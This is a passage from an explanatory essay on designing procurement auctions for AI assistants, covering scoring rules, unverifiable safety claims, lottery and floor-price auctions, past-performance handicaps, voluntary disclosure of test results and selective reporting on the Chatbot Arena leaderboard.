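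They then ask how much a buyer loses by running a scoring auction instead of the best procedure. They measure this against the extra gain that the best procedure offers over an auction that always produces the efficient outcome. They don't use a percentage of the buyer's total gain, because adding a constant to the value of the product would change that percentage without changing anything else. The best scoring auction captures more than two-thirds of the extra gain on average, but it requires the buyer to choose its credit for quality carefully. If the buyer credits quality at its true value, the auction produces the efficient outcome and captures essentially none of the extra gain. Bargaining with vendors one at a time, without returning to earlier ones, often leaves the buyer worse off than the efficient auction does.

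### Formulas that spoil the result

Many buyers use formulas that are not linear in price. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* lists the ratio of price to quality as one rule in use. Under this rule, the city would buy the assistant with the lowest price per percentage point of safety. If A, B and C all bid honestly at cost, their prices per point are about $4,211, $4,118 and $3,571, so C wins even though it offers the city the least. If C then had to match only B's ratio, the city would pay it about $288,000 and gain about $412,000, which is $88,000 less than it gained by choosing A.

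With a ratio, the quality a vendor offers also depends on how strong its competition is. A vendor that adds a percentage point can raise its price by its target price per point. If B's target is $8,000, both of its cheaper improvements are worth making. If strong rivals force the target down to $5,000, only the $4,000 improvement is worth making, so stronger competition makes the assistant less safe.

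Another common approach reserves some of the total points for price and gives all of them to the lowest bid. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) studies vendors whose quality scores are fixed and public, as in the honest version of the running example, and points out that this approach limits how many points a vendor can gain by cutting its price. When price carries little weight, a vendor with a low quality score can't win at any price. The District of Columbia's template allots at most 25 of its 100 points to price, so a vendor 26 technical points behind the leader would lose even if it offered its system for free.

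Even with a linear rule, vendors no longer choose quality and price separately if they must invest in quality before they know who has won. A vendor that expects to win has more reason to invest, so its quality depends on the competition. AI vendors are in this position because they do much of their safety work before any tender opens. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) shows that a first-score auction with a carefully chosen linear rule is still the best of the procedures that treat all vendors alike. The rule is harder to choose, though, because the buyer must ensure that vendors can't gain by changing quality and price together.

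### Minimum standards and beauty contests

Asker and Cantillon prove that a city does better on average with a scoring auction that uses its true valuation than with the simpler method of setting a minimum safety rate and taking the cheapest vendor that meets it. This holds whatever the minimum is. Vendors have no reason to exceed a minimum, so the city gives up any extra quality they could have supplied for less than it is worth to the city.

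The running example shows why the minimum is hard to pick. Suppose the cheapest qualifying vendor wins and the city pays it the next-lowest qualifying bid. With a minimum of 70%, C wins, the city pays $350,000, and its gain is $350,000. With a minimum of 85%, B wins, the city pays A's cost of $400,000, and its gain is $450,000. With a minimum of 95%, only A qualifies, and with nobody to undercut it, A can ask for almost the full $950,000. With the scoring auction, the city gains $500,000 and doesn't have to guess the right minimum.

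In a beauty contest, the buyer keeps its valuation private. The buyer still does as well as in a scoring auction if bidding is open and goes on for many rounds, because vendors can learn what it likes by trial and error. It does worse when each vendor submits one sealed bid under a second-price rule, because vendors sometimes offer the wrong mix of price and quality.

Buyers can also invite each vendor to submit a menu of prices and qualities. In the open and second-price formats, buyers do as well with menus as with a scoring auction. When the winner receives the price it asked, either can be better for the buyer. Asker and Cantillon analyse a case with two kinds of buyer, where the one that cares more about quality may do better with menus and the other may do better with a scoring auction. Menus take more work to prepare, which may put some vendors off.

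### The auction reveals costs

In the honest solution, the city already knew the safety rates and learned only the costs from the bids. The dominant-strategy result applies only to what vendors ask to be paid, so it doesn't show that they will report everything truthfully. Che treats the quality in a bid as a promise rather than a report, and assumes that the winner keeps it.

Asker and Cantillon state that all their results assume contractible quality. Their main real-world example, "A+B bidding", fits this assumption well. American highway agencies score a contractor on its price plus the number of days it says the job will take, with each day charged at the estimated cost of the delay to drivers. By 2003, 38 states used this method for large projects. A contractor that promises 60 days and takes 80 can't hide it, and the agencies adjust its payment accordingly.

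A city could treat safety the same way by making the score binding instead of the offer. Vendor A would owe the city a score of $500,000, so if it delivered 93% instead of 95%, its price would drop from $450,000 to $430,000. But someone has to establish that the rate was 93%. If the buyer can't check, vendors can raise their scores just by claiming higher rates, and the auction no longer gives them a reason to bid honestly.

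Recent proposals for auctions among AI companies rest on the same assumption. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) proposes a second-score auction for companies that sell access to language models. These companies can make a model work longer on each answer and charge for the extra computing, even when the answer barely improves. In one example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and the user values each percentage point at $0.02. The extra 20 points are worth $0.40 to the user but cost the provider $0.75. With a 25% markup on cost, however, the provider earns four times as much from the expensive mode, and it can choose that mode without losing the user to a weaker rival.

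In the auction, providers bid a quality and a price, and the winner must match the runner-up's score. A provider does best by choosing the amount of computing that maximises value minus cost, and bidding that cost. In this example, the winner would switch to the cheap mode, raising the combined gain of user and provider from $0.80 to $1.15. But the user's gain would fall from $0.55 to $0.50, because the rival's best score is only $0.50. A second-score auction selects the right vendor and quality, but it needs a strong runner-up to bring the price down.

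Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated the auction with real models answering school mathematics questions. With nine competing models, users gained 29% more than in the ordinary market, and providers' profit fell by 28%. With three reasoning models, users gained only 2.8% more, and providers' profit tripled.

In an extended version of the auction, the platform keeps quality bids honest by grading a sample of the winner's answers and paying the winner the value of the measured quality minus the runner-up's score. If C claimed 95% and bid its true cost, it would win with a score of $700,000. The platform would then measure C's quality at 70%, worth $700,000, and pay C $700,000 − $550,000 = $150,000 for a system that costs $250,000. The measurement can be noisy as long as it is right on average. Artola Velasco and colleagues think this is practical for tasks like coding, where software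 can grade the answers, and less practical where good measures of quality don't yet exist.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a related platform that sends a user's questions to the cheapest provider above a quality threshold. Its truthfulness result is also about costs. Providers do best by bidding their honest estimate of the average cost of an answer.

### An auction for regulators

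Unlike a buyer, a regulator wants every company to make its models safer, and it may approve many of them. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Zora Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction for this purpose. A company's "bid" is the money it spends on making its model comply with the regulator's standard. The company never gets this money back, so this is an all-pay auction.

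The regulator first announces a minimum level of compliance. Companies then build their models and submit them. The regulator tests each one, rejects any that fall short and clears the rest for release. Finally, it pairs the approved models at random and gives the maker of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval next time.

Without the premium, a company would spend just enough to reach the minimum, or stay out if release wasn't worth that much. With it, the company has a reason to go further. Let v be what the premium is worth to a company and F(v) the share of competitors to whom it is worth less. The equilibrium spending is

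cost of the minimum + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

If competitors' values were spread evenly between zero and $100,000, a company that valued the premium at $60,000 would beat 60% of them. Its expected prize would be $36,000, and it would spend $18,000 beyond the minimum to compete for the premium.

In simulations, the premium raised spending on compliance by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a bare minimum standard. The gains nearly disappeared when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to meet. The simulated companies follow the equilibrium formula, with values drawn from standard probability distributions, so these figures illustrate the theory rather than forecast real results.

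The 20% is also an increase in money, which improves safety only if higher spending reliably makes a model more compliant. Bornstein and colleagues assume that it does and give one piece of evidence. They trained image classifiers on faces, and when they raised a minority group's share of the training images from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This result makes the assumption plausible for one kind of fairness, where more money buys more balanced data.

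The regulator in this auction measures compliance itself, so companies don't have to describe their own models. It uses test data of the same kind that the companies use. Bornstein and colleagues assume the regulator's results are correct and leave a realistic way of testing to future work. They suggest that companies could give the regulator access to the model or its weights, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep companies truthful. Without a sound test, a company that found a cheap way to score well would win the premium over one that had spent money on making its model safer.

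## What happens when the buyer cannot check safety claims?

In the running example, the scoring auction earned the city $500,000 because the city already knew the three safety rates. Now suppose the city knows only what the vendors claim, and nobody will test those claims before or after the award. The city still credits $10,000 per percentage point and runs the same second-score auction.

Every vendor will claim 100%, since the claim costs nothing. A vendor that would have lost may now win, and one that would have won anyway can collect $10,000 more for each extra point. Vendors still have no reason to misstate their costs, so the scores come out like this:

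| Vendor | True safety rate | Cost | Score if all are honest | Score if all claim 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | $400,000 | $550,000 | $600,000 |
| B | 85% | $350,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| C | 70% | $250,000 | $450,000 | $750,000 |

C wins and has to match B's score of $650,000, so the city pays it $350,000 and C earns $100,000. The assistant is actually worth $700,000, so the city gains $350,000, not the $650,000 it appears to gain on paper. That is $150,000 less than it gained when everyone was honest. If C alone had told the truth, it would have scored $450,000 and lost to B.

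### More points and more bidders

Giving safety more weight would not change the result. If the city credits $50,000 a point instead of $10,000, every vendor's score rises by $4 million. The scores still differ only by the vendors' costs, so C wins again and receives the same $350,000. *Public Procurement with Unverifiable Quality* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2016) notes in a footnote that firms would always bid the highest possible quality, so the quality part of the score would stop mattering. In the paper's own model, firms bid only a price.

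A better-designed questionnaire would not help either. A vendor's profit is its payment minus its cost, so its true safety rate does not directly affect its profit. Two vendors with the same cost but different safety rates therefore gain equally from giving the same answer, and the city can't design a question that only the safer one wants to answer with "95%". Lopomo and colleagues prove that the buyer loses nothing by ignoring quality claims. The most it can do is learn the vendors' costs and guess their quality from those.

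The city can't make full use of that guess. Suppose it believes expensive vendors are safer and lets a vendor reporting a cost of $400,000 win more often than one reporting $250,000. If the terms are good enough for A, they are even better for C, which spends $150,000 less than A when it wins, so C will report $400,000 too. In any procedure where vendors report their costs truthfully, a cheap vendor must win at least as often as an expensive one. The most the city can do is stop favouring cheap vendors, for instance by drawing lots.

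Extra bidders can hurt a buyer who cannot check safety claims, even though buyers usually want as many bidders as possible. With only A and B in the tender, B would win at a price of $400,000 and the city would gain $450,000. With C also bidding, the gain falls to $350,000. If a vendor D entered with an assistant that was 40% safe and cost $150,000, D would win at a price of $250,000 and the city's gain would fall to $150,000.

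Lopomo and colleagues work out when this happens in general. Let v(c) be what the product of a vendor with cost c is worth to the buyer, on average. For a buyer that cares only about its own gain, the quantity that matters is

w(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the share of vendors with costs below c, and f(c) is the density of vendors at that cost. The last term reflects the profit that the buyer must leave to cheaper vendors so that they don't overstate their costs. In an ordinary auction that always buys, the buyer's expected gain equals the expected w of the cheapest bidder. The cheapest of 20 bidders will probably have a lower cost than the cheapest of three. So if w rises with cost among the cheapest vendors, adding bidders eventually makes the buyer worse off.

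### When to make offers instead

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, found that auctions are frequently inefficient when sellers have private information about quality. Often the buyer does best to put the suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that a buyer who awards the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the lowest-quality object.

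Zhang restates their conditions for vendors who look alike to the buyer. If w falls as cost rises, an ordinary auction with a maximum price is best. w can fall even when quality rises with cost, if quality rises too slowly to be worth paying for. If w rises over the whole range of costs, the buyer should drop price competition and choose a vendor at random, at a price that any of them would accept. Sequential offers at that price have the same result, because the first vendor on the list accepts and gets the contract.

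The city could offer $400,000, which just covers A's cost, to a vendor it picks at random. The three assistants are worth $833,333 on average, so its average gain is $433,333. That is $83,333 more than it gets from the auction with free claims, even though it pays $50,000 more. (If it happened to know C's exact cost, it could offer everyone $250,000, get C's assistant and gain $450,000. But the vendors' costs are private.)

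Asker and Cantillon found against bargaining with vendors one at a time, but they assumed that the contract could enforce quality. If it can't, the buyer has reason to worry about the lowest bidder.

A buyer that knows something about the vendors can also do better than approaching them in random order. If the city had good reason to approach A first, it would gain $550,000, more than in the honest auction. Albano and colleagues see this line of research as a case for negotiating with a small set of highly reputable suppliers. Their argument depends on the reputation coming from someone's experience with the product rather than from the vendor's advertising.

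In *Duality in Procurement Design* (2003), Manelli and Vincent looked for the conditions under which auctions, offers or combinations of the two are optimal.

### The lowball lottery

In many markets w probably rises at first and then falls. The cheapest suppliers cut corners, but beyond some point a higher cost mostly reflects inefficiency. Lopomo and colleagues propose the lowball lottery auction for this case.

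The buyer announces a floor price and, if it wants one, a reserve price, which is the most it will pay. Vendors submit sealed bids between the two. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. If several vendors bid the floor, the buyer draws lots among them and pays the winner the floor price.

As in the second-score auction, a vendor has a best strategy whatever its rivals do. It bids its cost if that lies between the floor and the reserve, bids the floor if its cost is lower, and stays out if its cost is above the reserve. Vendors with low costs can still win, but they can't underbid slightly more expensive rivals by going below the floor. With a floor of $350,000, A would bid $400,000 and lose, and a lottery would decide between B and C. The city would gain $425,000 on average.

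The buyer keeps raising the floor as long as the next vendor this brings into the lottery has a w at least as high as the average w of the vendors already in it. Lopomo and colleagues illustrate this with two suppliers whose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which we can read as millions of dollars. A supplier with cost c delivers something worth 4c − 2c². A supplier with a cost of $200,000 thus delivers $720,000 of value, and one with a cost of $800,000 delivers $1.92 million.

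In this case w(c) = 2c − 2c². The average of w over all suppliers with costs below p is p − 2p²/3, which equals w(p) at p = 3/4. With a floor of $750,000, the buyer gains about $369,000 on average, compared with about $333,000 from either an ordinary auction or a pure lottery.

The best floor doesn't depend on how many vendors bid, and once it is in place, extra bidders help the buyer again. A government buyer that also counted the vendors' profits as a benefit would set a higher floor, because the money it saves by lowering the floor is money the vendors lose. In this example, it would choose the pure lottery.

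Some buyers already try to keep out suspiciously cheap suppliers by discarding the lowest and highest bids. Lopomo and colleagues explain how this can backfire. If every vendor expects the others to bid $1 million, a vendor that bids less will only be excluded, so they can all keep bidding $1 million. The same can happen at any higher price. A floor that the buyer sets in advance avoids this problem. Certain Medicare auctions and some Japanese tenders have floor prices, though nobody designed them as optimal lotteries.

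Lopomo and colleagues estimated how much a buyer would gain from the lottery auction, with data from Italian public tenders run as first-price auctions. They had an estimated distribution of suppliers' costs and records of how late the winners finished and how far they overran the price. They assumed that delays and overruns reduce the value of the work linearly. They didn't know how strongly a supplier's cost was linked to its quality, so they tried every possible strength. With the strongest possible link, the government would have gained 15% more from the lottery auction than from the first-price auction. At half that strength, it would have gained about 2.5% more, and with no link, it would have gained nothing extra.

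Lopomo and colleagues say that they aren't giving policy advice and that they skipped the robustness checks such advice would need. The 15% figure is the upper end, and a buyer that doesn't know how closely cost tracks quality can't tell how far below 15% its own case falls.

Their basic model treats quality as a fixed trait of the supplier, but they also sketch a version in which the winner decides how hard to work after getting the contract. The expected fine for poor work is too small to deter slacking. A supplier that saves nothing by slacking makes full effort at a total cost of 1. The supplier that saves the most by slacking makes half the effort, and its total cost is 0.75, including the expected fine. It can therefore underbid the first supplier. An AI vendor that plans to stop maintaining its filters once the contract starts would have the same advantage.

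### Leaving gaps in the middle

A bid floor addresses problems among the cheapest vendors. In the March 2026 version of *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang shows that the problems may occur in other cost ranges, and that the buyer should then forbid bids in those ranges. In a bid-restricted auction, vendors may bid only within certain intervals. A vendor whose cost falls in a gap between intervals must bid the bottom of the next interval, where it ties with every other vendor from that gap.

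Zhang's example is a machine that earns the buyer a steady income until it breaks down. Costs again run from 0 to 1, and more expensive machines last longer. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.346 adds only about 0.26 to the machine's value, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.70. The best rule for two vendors is to allow any bid from 0 to 0.346, or a bid of exactly 1. Cheap vendors compete on price as usual, and the rest enter a lottery. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 from an ordinary second-price auction and 0.394 from choosing at random. A floor price alone would not increase the buyer's gain here.

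The gap gives vendors a reason to underbid, which Zhang has to remove. Suppose a vendor has a cost of 0.5 and its rival has bid 1. If the vendor also bids 1, it wins the lottery half the time and earns 0.25 on average. If it bids 0.346 instead, it wins for certain, and under the ordinary rule it would receive the rival's bid of 1 and earn 0.5. Zhang therefore cuts the winner's payment in such cases to 0.673, halfway between the two sides of the gap. Underbidding then earns the vendor only 0.173, less than the 0.25 it expects from the lottery, so it bids 1.

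Some AI products may resemble this example. A city might care little whether an assistant is 60% or 70% safe, since it would have to check every answer either way. It might care a great deal about an improvement from 98% to 99.9%, which could let it stop checking. But to put the gaps in the right places, the city would need to know the whole curve relating cost to safety and how vendors' costs are distributed along it.

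### Does a safer AI system cost more?

A random draw, a price floor and a gap in the bids can each help only if cost is related to quality. This is plausible for road works but less clear for AI. Human review of risky answers and running a second model to check the first both cost money on every contract. But money that a vendor spent before the tender opened doesn't affect its bid. A vendor that spent $5 million on testing may have the same cost of serving one more city as a vendor that spent nothing, and the two will then bid the same. Among vendors that share an underlying model, differences in cost may come from office rents or sales staff.

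The link between safety and cost could even be reversed if the vendor with the best engineers is both the safest and the cheapest. Suppose the costs of A and C in the running example are swapped, so that A's 95% assistant costs $250,000 and C's 70% one costs $400,000. With free claims, A now wins at a price of $350,000 and the city gains $600,000. If the city instead offered $400,000 to a random vendor, it would gain $433,333 on average, which is $166,667 less. When safe systems were expensive, the same lottery gained the city $83,333 more than free claims did.

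A city that doesn't know which case it is in has little reason to give up price competition. To find out, it would have to measure the safety of many systems and compare the results with what they cost to supply, and vendors might change their models before it finished. A city that could measure safety that well might do better to test the bidders' systems directly.

A lottery also doesn't make vendors safer. These models are mostly about which of several existing suppliers should win. Once C is in the draw at a fixed price, raising its safety rate to 80% wouldn't improve its chances.

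### The value of the next contract

A city usually buys more than once, and it learns about an assistant by using it. It can remember that an assistant seemed unsafe even if it can't prove this in court. Albano and colleagues show how a buyer can use that memory to get quality that no contract could enforce.

In one model, two firms compete repeatedly for the same contract. The buyer sees the quality after delivery but can't prove it to a court. If a firm delivers lower quality than the buyer asked for, the buyer handicaps it in later tenders by adding an amount to its bid when comparing prices. If the firm wins, the buyer still pays its actual bid.

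Suppose two vendors compete in a series of tenders. Before each tender, each vendor's cost is equally likely to be low or $120,000 higher. Keeping the assistant safe costs the winner another $20,000. A vendor makes a profit only when its own cost is low and its rival's is high, which happens a quarter of the time, so it earns $30,000 per tender on average. If there were only one tender, the winner would skip the safety work and keep the $20,000.

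Now the city threatens a permanent handicap of $60,000. A vendor that cheats saves $20,000 today. In later tenders it goes on saving that amount, so the handicap leaves it only $40,000 behind its rival, and it loses a quarter of that, $10,000, per tender on average. Let δ be what a dollar from the next tender is worth to the vendor today. Cheating doesn't pay if

δ ≥ saving / (saving + loss per later tender) = 20,000 / (20,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.67.

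A handicap of $140,000 or more effectively excludes the vendor from future tenders, because it can never win again. It then loses the full $30,000 each time, so a δ of 0.4 is enough. Either way, if the threat works, the city never applies the handicap, so the threat costs it nothing.

The city should base the handicap on what the vendor saves by cheating, not on the harm to residents, because the savings are what tempt the vendor to cheat. The handicap doesn't have to be permanent. If vendors care about later tenders almost as much as the present one, a $60,000 handicap lasting two tenders is enough to deter cheating, as is a handicap that shuts the vendor out of one tender.

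For AI vendors, δ may be low, since it reflects both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next tender. A start-up selling a chatbot to a city may doubt that it will still exist in three years, or that anyone will still be buying chatbots. If it values a dollar from the next tender at 50 cents today, the $60,000 handicap won't stop it from cheating, though the threat of losing every later contract would. The city could also hold tenders more often. Albano and colleagues point out that frequent dealings and a large handicap can substitute for each other, so a one-year contract might do more for safety than a three-year one with the same clauses.

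The assumption that the buyer sees quality perfectly once it has the product is harder to meet. New York's technology office reported a higher accuracy for its own chatbot, which was already in service, than the auditors later calculated. Residents who get a confident wrong answer about a permit may never find out, so counting complaints would miss those errors. Albano and colleagues expect permanent punishments to stop working when the buyer sees quality only imperfectly. They think temporary ones could probably still work, but they leave the analysis to others.

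They also assume that the buyer must carry out its threats. A follow-up paper, *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2025), drops this assumption and compares handicaps with the threat of lowering the maximum price for every vendor if the winner cheats. Setting a low maximum from the start can save the buyer money, but it leads to lower quality, and sometimes no vendor can afford to bid. The handicap is better when the project and its quality matter a lot to the buyer.

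Whether a buyer may use handicaps depends on its location. According to Albano and colleagues, American federal agencies have wide discretion to score bidders on past performance, but European public buyers can use past performance only to exclude a firm, and only after failures serious enough to have led to early termination, damages or a similar penalty.

### A record that counts towards the score

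The best evidence that past-performance scoring works comes from ACEA, a large Italian utility. It used to give maintenance and similar jobs to whichever contractor bid lowest. In 2007, as Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, it began to score bidders on their records as well. The formula was

score = α × discount + (1 − α) × reputation index,

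where the discount is the price cut that a contractor offers, the index is its average performance over the past year, and α is the weight on price. Andreyanov and colleagues found that contractors had been complying with 25% of the safety and quality items that ACEA audited. After the reform they complied with 90%. Every contractor improved, on every item, and the improvement lasted. ACEA paid virtually nothing extra for it.

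This is a very large effect, but ACEA's auditors used a list of requirements and recorded which ones each contractor had met, rather than taking the contractors' word. The result supports combining reputation with inspection. A city that scored AI vendors on past performance without testing their systems would have much less information to put into the index.

An AI vendor may replace its model several times within the one-year window, and last year's error rate is then weak evidence of how safe the current system is. The rate can still give the vendor a reason to spend on safety, because a company that spends too little can foresee that it will lose points later, whichever model it is selling by then. This incentive is weaker for a contractor that only resells another company's model and had no control over the fault.

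Many AI vendors are new and have no record. Giving them a score of zero protects the incumbents, but if the city gives them full marks, a vendor with a bad record may come back under another name. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) tested how scoring past performance affects newcomers in a laboratory experiment where suppliers competed repeatedly on price and quality. Some scoring schemes kept entrants out, but well-designed ones brought in more entrants and raised quality at no extra cost to the buyer.

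Cities could make records more useful by sharing them. If the members of the GovAI Coalition pooled their experience, a vendor that cheated one city would risk its business with hundreds of public bodies, many of which will buy long before that city does again. For this to work, members would have to add their own test results and incident reports to the vendors' forms in the coalition's registry.

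## Will vendors reveal bad test results on their own?

A test result that comes with its questions and answers is better evidence than a bare claim of "95% safe", because the city can repeat the test. Vendor C could withhold its 70% score, but it couldn't produce a genuine record showing 95%. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a buyer in this position may learn everything it needs, even if no rule forces sellers to disclose.

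### Why silence looks bad

Suppose vendors A, B and C have true safety rates of 95%, 85% and 70%, and each has a genuine test result that matches its rate. The city knows the three rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody discloses, the city's best estimate for each vendor is the average, 83.3%. A can raise its estimate to 95% by showing its result, so it does. A vendor that stays silent must then be at 85% or 70%, which averages 77.5%, so B shows its result too. The city now knows C's rate whether or not C discloses it.

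The argument works for any number of vendors. The best vendor in a silent group is always better than the group's average, so it gains by revealing its result. This repeats until only the worst vendor is still silent, a process economists call unravelling. If all three vendors stayed silent and were each assigned 83.3%, C would win the second-score auction at a price of $350,000 and the city would gain $350,000, the same as when claims were free. When the vendors reveal their rates, A wins and the city gains $500,000, which is $150,000 more.

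Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this for a seller who may be as vague as they like but may not lie. A vendor at 85% could say "at least 80%", for instance. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's data and r(x) the report. The seller could always show x itself, so any other report they choose must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

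But a buyer who understands the seller's motives isn't fooled on average, so the two sides must have the same average over all possible data. Since the left side is never smaller, the two sides must always be equal. The seller therefore never hides anything that matters to the buyer by being vague.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to review only k of the seller's N pieces of data. The seller then shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a vendor has run 20 tests and the city's form has room for three, the city should assume the three results are the best of the 20.

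That requires the city to know that there were 20. In effect, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens if the buyer can't. Suppose C runs 20 tests of 100 random cases each and reports only the best. On average it could truthfully report about 78%, and the city couldn't distinguish that score from the result of a single test.

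### Why vendors can stay silent anyway

Of the 39 vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, 21 left performance results off their forms. That would be unlikely if unravelling worked in practice, so some part of the argument must be wrong, and there are several possibilities.

Disclosure may be expensive, or help competitors, as some of those vendors feared. Suppose it costs $100,000 to produce a result that the city can check. Once A has disclosed, B can raise the score the city credits it with only from 77.5% to 85%, and so charge at most $75,000 more. B therefore stays silent, and the city can't tell it from C.

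Sometimes the information itself helps a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after finding verifiable evidence of it. Rivals can infer from the warning something about how far the laboratory's research has come, and may respond by investing sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories more, so they withhold warnings more often, and the companies that stay silent may be the ones with the most to report. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a warning leads a rival to invest sooner. A sealed proposal to a city has a similar advantage over a public registry.

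A silent vendor may also have nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information. Suppose each vendor has a test result with probability one half, and the city doesn't know which vendors do. A and B disclose if they can, and C never does. The silent group then includes untested vendors of every kind as well as a tested C, and its average rate is

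(½ × 83.3% + ⅙ × 70%) / (½ + ⅙) = 80%.

If C hides its result, it gets a credit of 80% and a score of $550,000, as high as A's honest score. If A has no result to show, it also gets 80%, and its score is only $400,000. The credit for a silent vendor falls as testing becomes more common. If 90% of vendors had a result, a silent one would get about 73%.

Some vendors may avoid testing so that they don't learn of bad results. If tests were free and secret, every vendor would run them, since it could always hide a bad result. But tests leave records that an auditor or a court might find. A vendor whose test showed 70% can't plausibly claim it believed the figure was 95%, while a vendor that never tested can say it was just optimistic. A rule that punishes vendors for hiding bad results, but not for having no results, gives them a reason not to test.

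Finally, the buyer may not draw the right conclusion from silence. An official who gives a blank answer average marks credits C with about 83%. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that when AI products are easily substituted, companies can win more users with signs of trustworthiness than with information that users can verify. In a tender, a confident tone and a polished brochure could likewise help a vendor more than verifiable information would.

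The city can deal with several of these problems by writing the sceptical inference into its scoring rule, announcing that it will score any vendor without a checkable result at 70%, whatever the reason. Vendors would then gain nothing from hiding a result or avoiding a test, and officials wouldn't have to guess why a result was missing. The rule would be hard on a small vendor with a good system and no money for testing, so the city might have to pay for the tests itself.

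### Can rivals supply what a vendor leaves out?

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition can protect even a naive buyer, who believes whatever anyone proves and infers nothing from silence. Suppose that whenever the buyer is about to make a wrong decision, some informed party would prefer the right one and can prove the facts that support it. That party will disclose those facts, so the buyer makes the decision it would have made with full information.

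In the running example, suppose A and B disclose their rates, C stays silent, and a naive city assumes C's rate is 83.3% when it is actually 70%. C wins with a score of $583,333, and the city pays $283,333 and gains $416,667. If A can prove C's actual rate, C's score falls to $450,000, A wins and earns $50,000, and the city gains $500,000. A would therefore pay up to $50,000 for the evidence.

If C's assistant is already in public use elsewhere, A can get such evidence by asking it questions. A will show the city only the worst answers, and C will respond with its best. The city can confirm that the harmful answers are real by asking the same questions again, but it can't infer how often the assistant gives them, because 20 harmful answers could come from 100 questions or from 10,000. A challenge like this is most useful for identifying a subject that the city can then test with its own random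 sample of questions. Since bids are sealed, the city would need to leave time for challenges after it opens them.

Rivals won't expose every problem. If all three assistants run on the same underlying model and share a weakness, none of the vendors gains by mentioning it. And if buying nothing would be best for the city, no vendor will want to prove that.

In AI benchmarking, a second party rarely reports a score for the same model on the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected results for 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% came from only one party. Both the developer and an outsider reported results for 180 pairings. In those cases, the outsiders provided 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers provided none.

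### Publishing the best of 27

A rival helped uncover the best-known case of selective reporting in AI. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they became suspicious when one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests.

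"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March. Visitors to the leaderboard saw one score without knowing how many others there had been, a case Milgrom left open.

A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, and the highest of several scores contains more good luck than a typical one. If ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ are the measured scores of n equally good versions, then for n of two or more

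E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ)] > E[ŝ₁].

Singh, Nan and colleagues tested how much this matters on the real site by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the scores were not meaningfully different. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider that publishes only the 1069 score still gets the higher rank.

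Arena's criticism of the size of the effect was stronger. The researchers simulated private testing and put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for and that Cohere had tested nine that year. Arena added that helping providers find their best model is good. That is fair, since buyers want the best version too, but the harm comes from the part of the score that is due to luck.

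New votes remove that part, and Arena has moved towards relying on them. If more than ten versions of a model had been tested in parallel, LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* labelled the score "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Under Arena's policy updated on April 30, 2026, any score that includes pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers may still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but they can't stop the test of a public model once it begins.

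A city could take the same approach by letting vendors test in private as much as they like, then running one fresh test on the version they offer. If C had picked a version that scored 78% by luck, that version would probably score around 70% on the new test.

Providers can also release near-identical models publicly and benefit when one ranks higher by luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using Arena scores from the start of 2026. In the simulation, adding one copy moved some models up seven or more places. Ranks are this sensitive because the models are closely matched, with the top model beating the 20th in only 58% of contests.

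Their remedy is to make each provider rank its own models, then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any model ranked above it by the same provider. If the provider of the two identical copies had ranked the one that scored 1069 first, its best score would have been 1069. If it had ranked the other first, both would have received 1052. The provider can't predict which copy will score higher, so entering two is, on average, about as good as entering one. This works even if the site can't tell which models are copies. In a tender, the city could likewise make vendors say which test will count before they run it.

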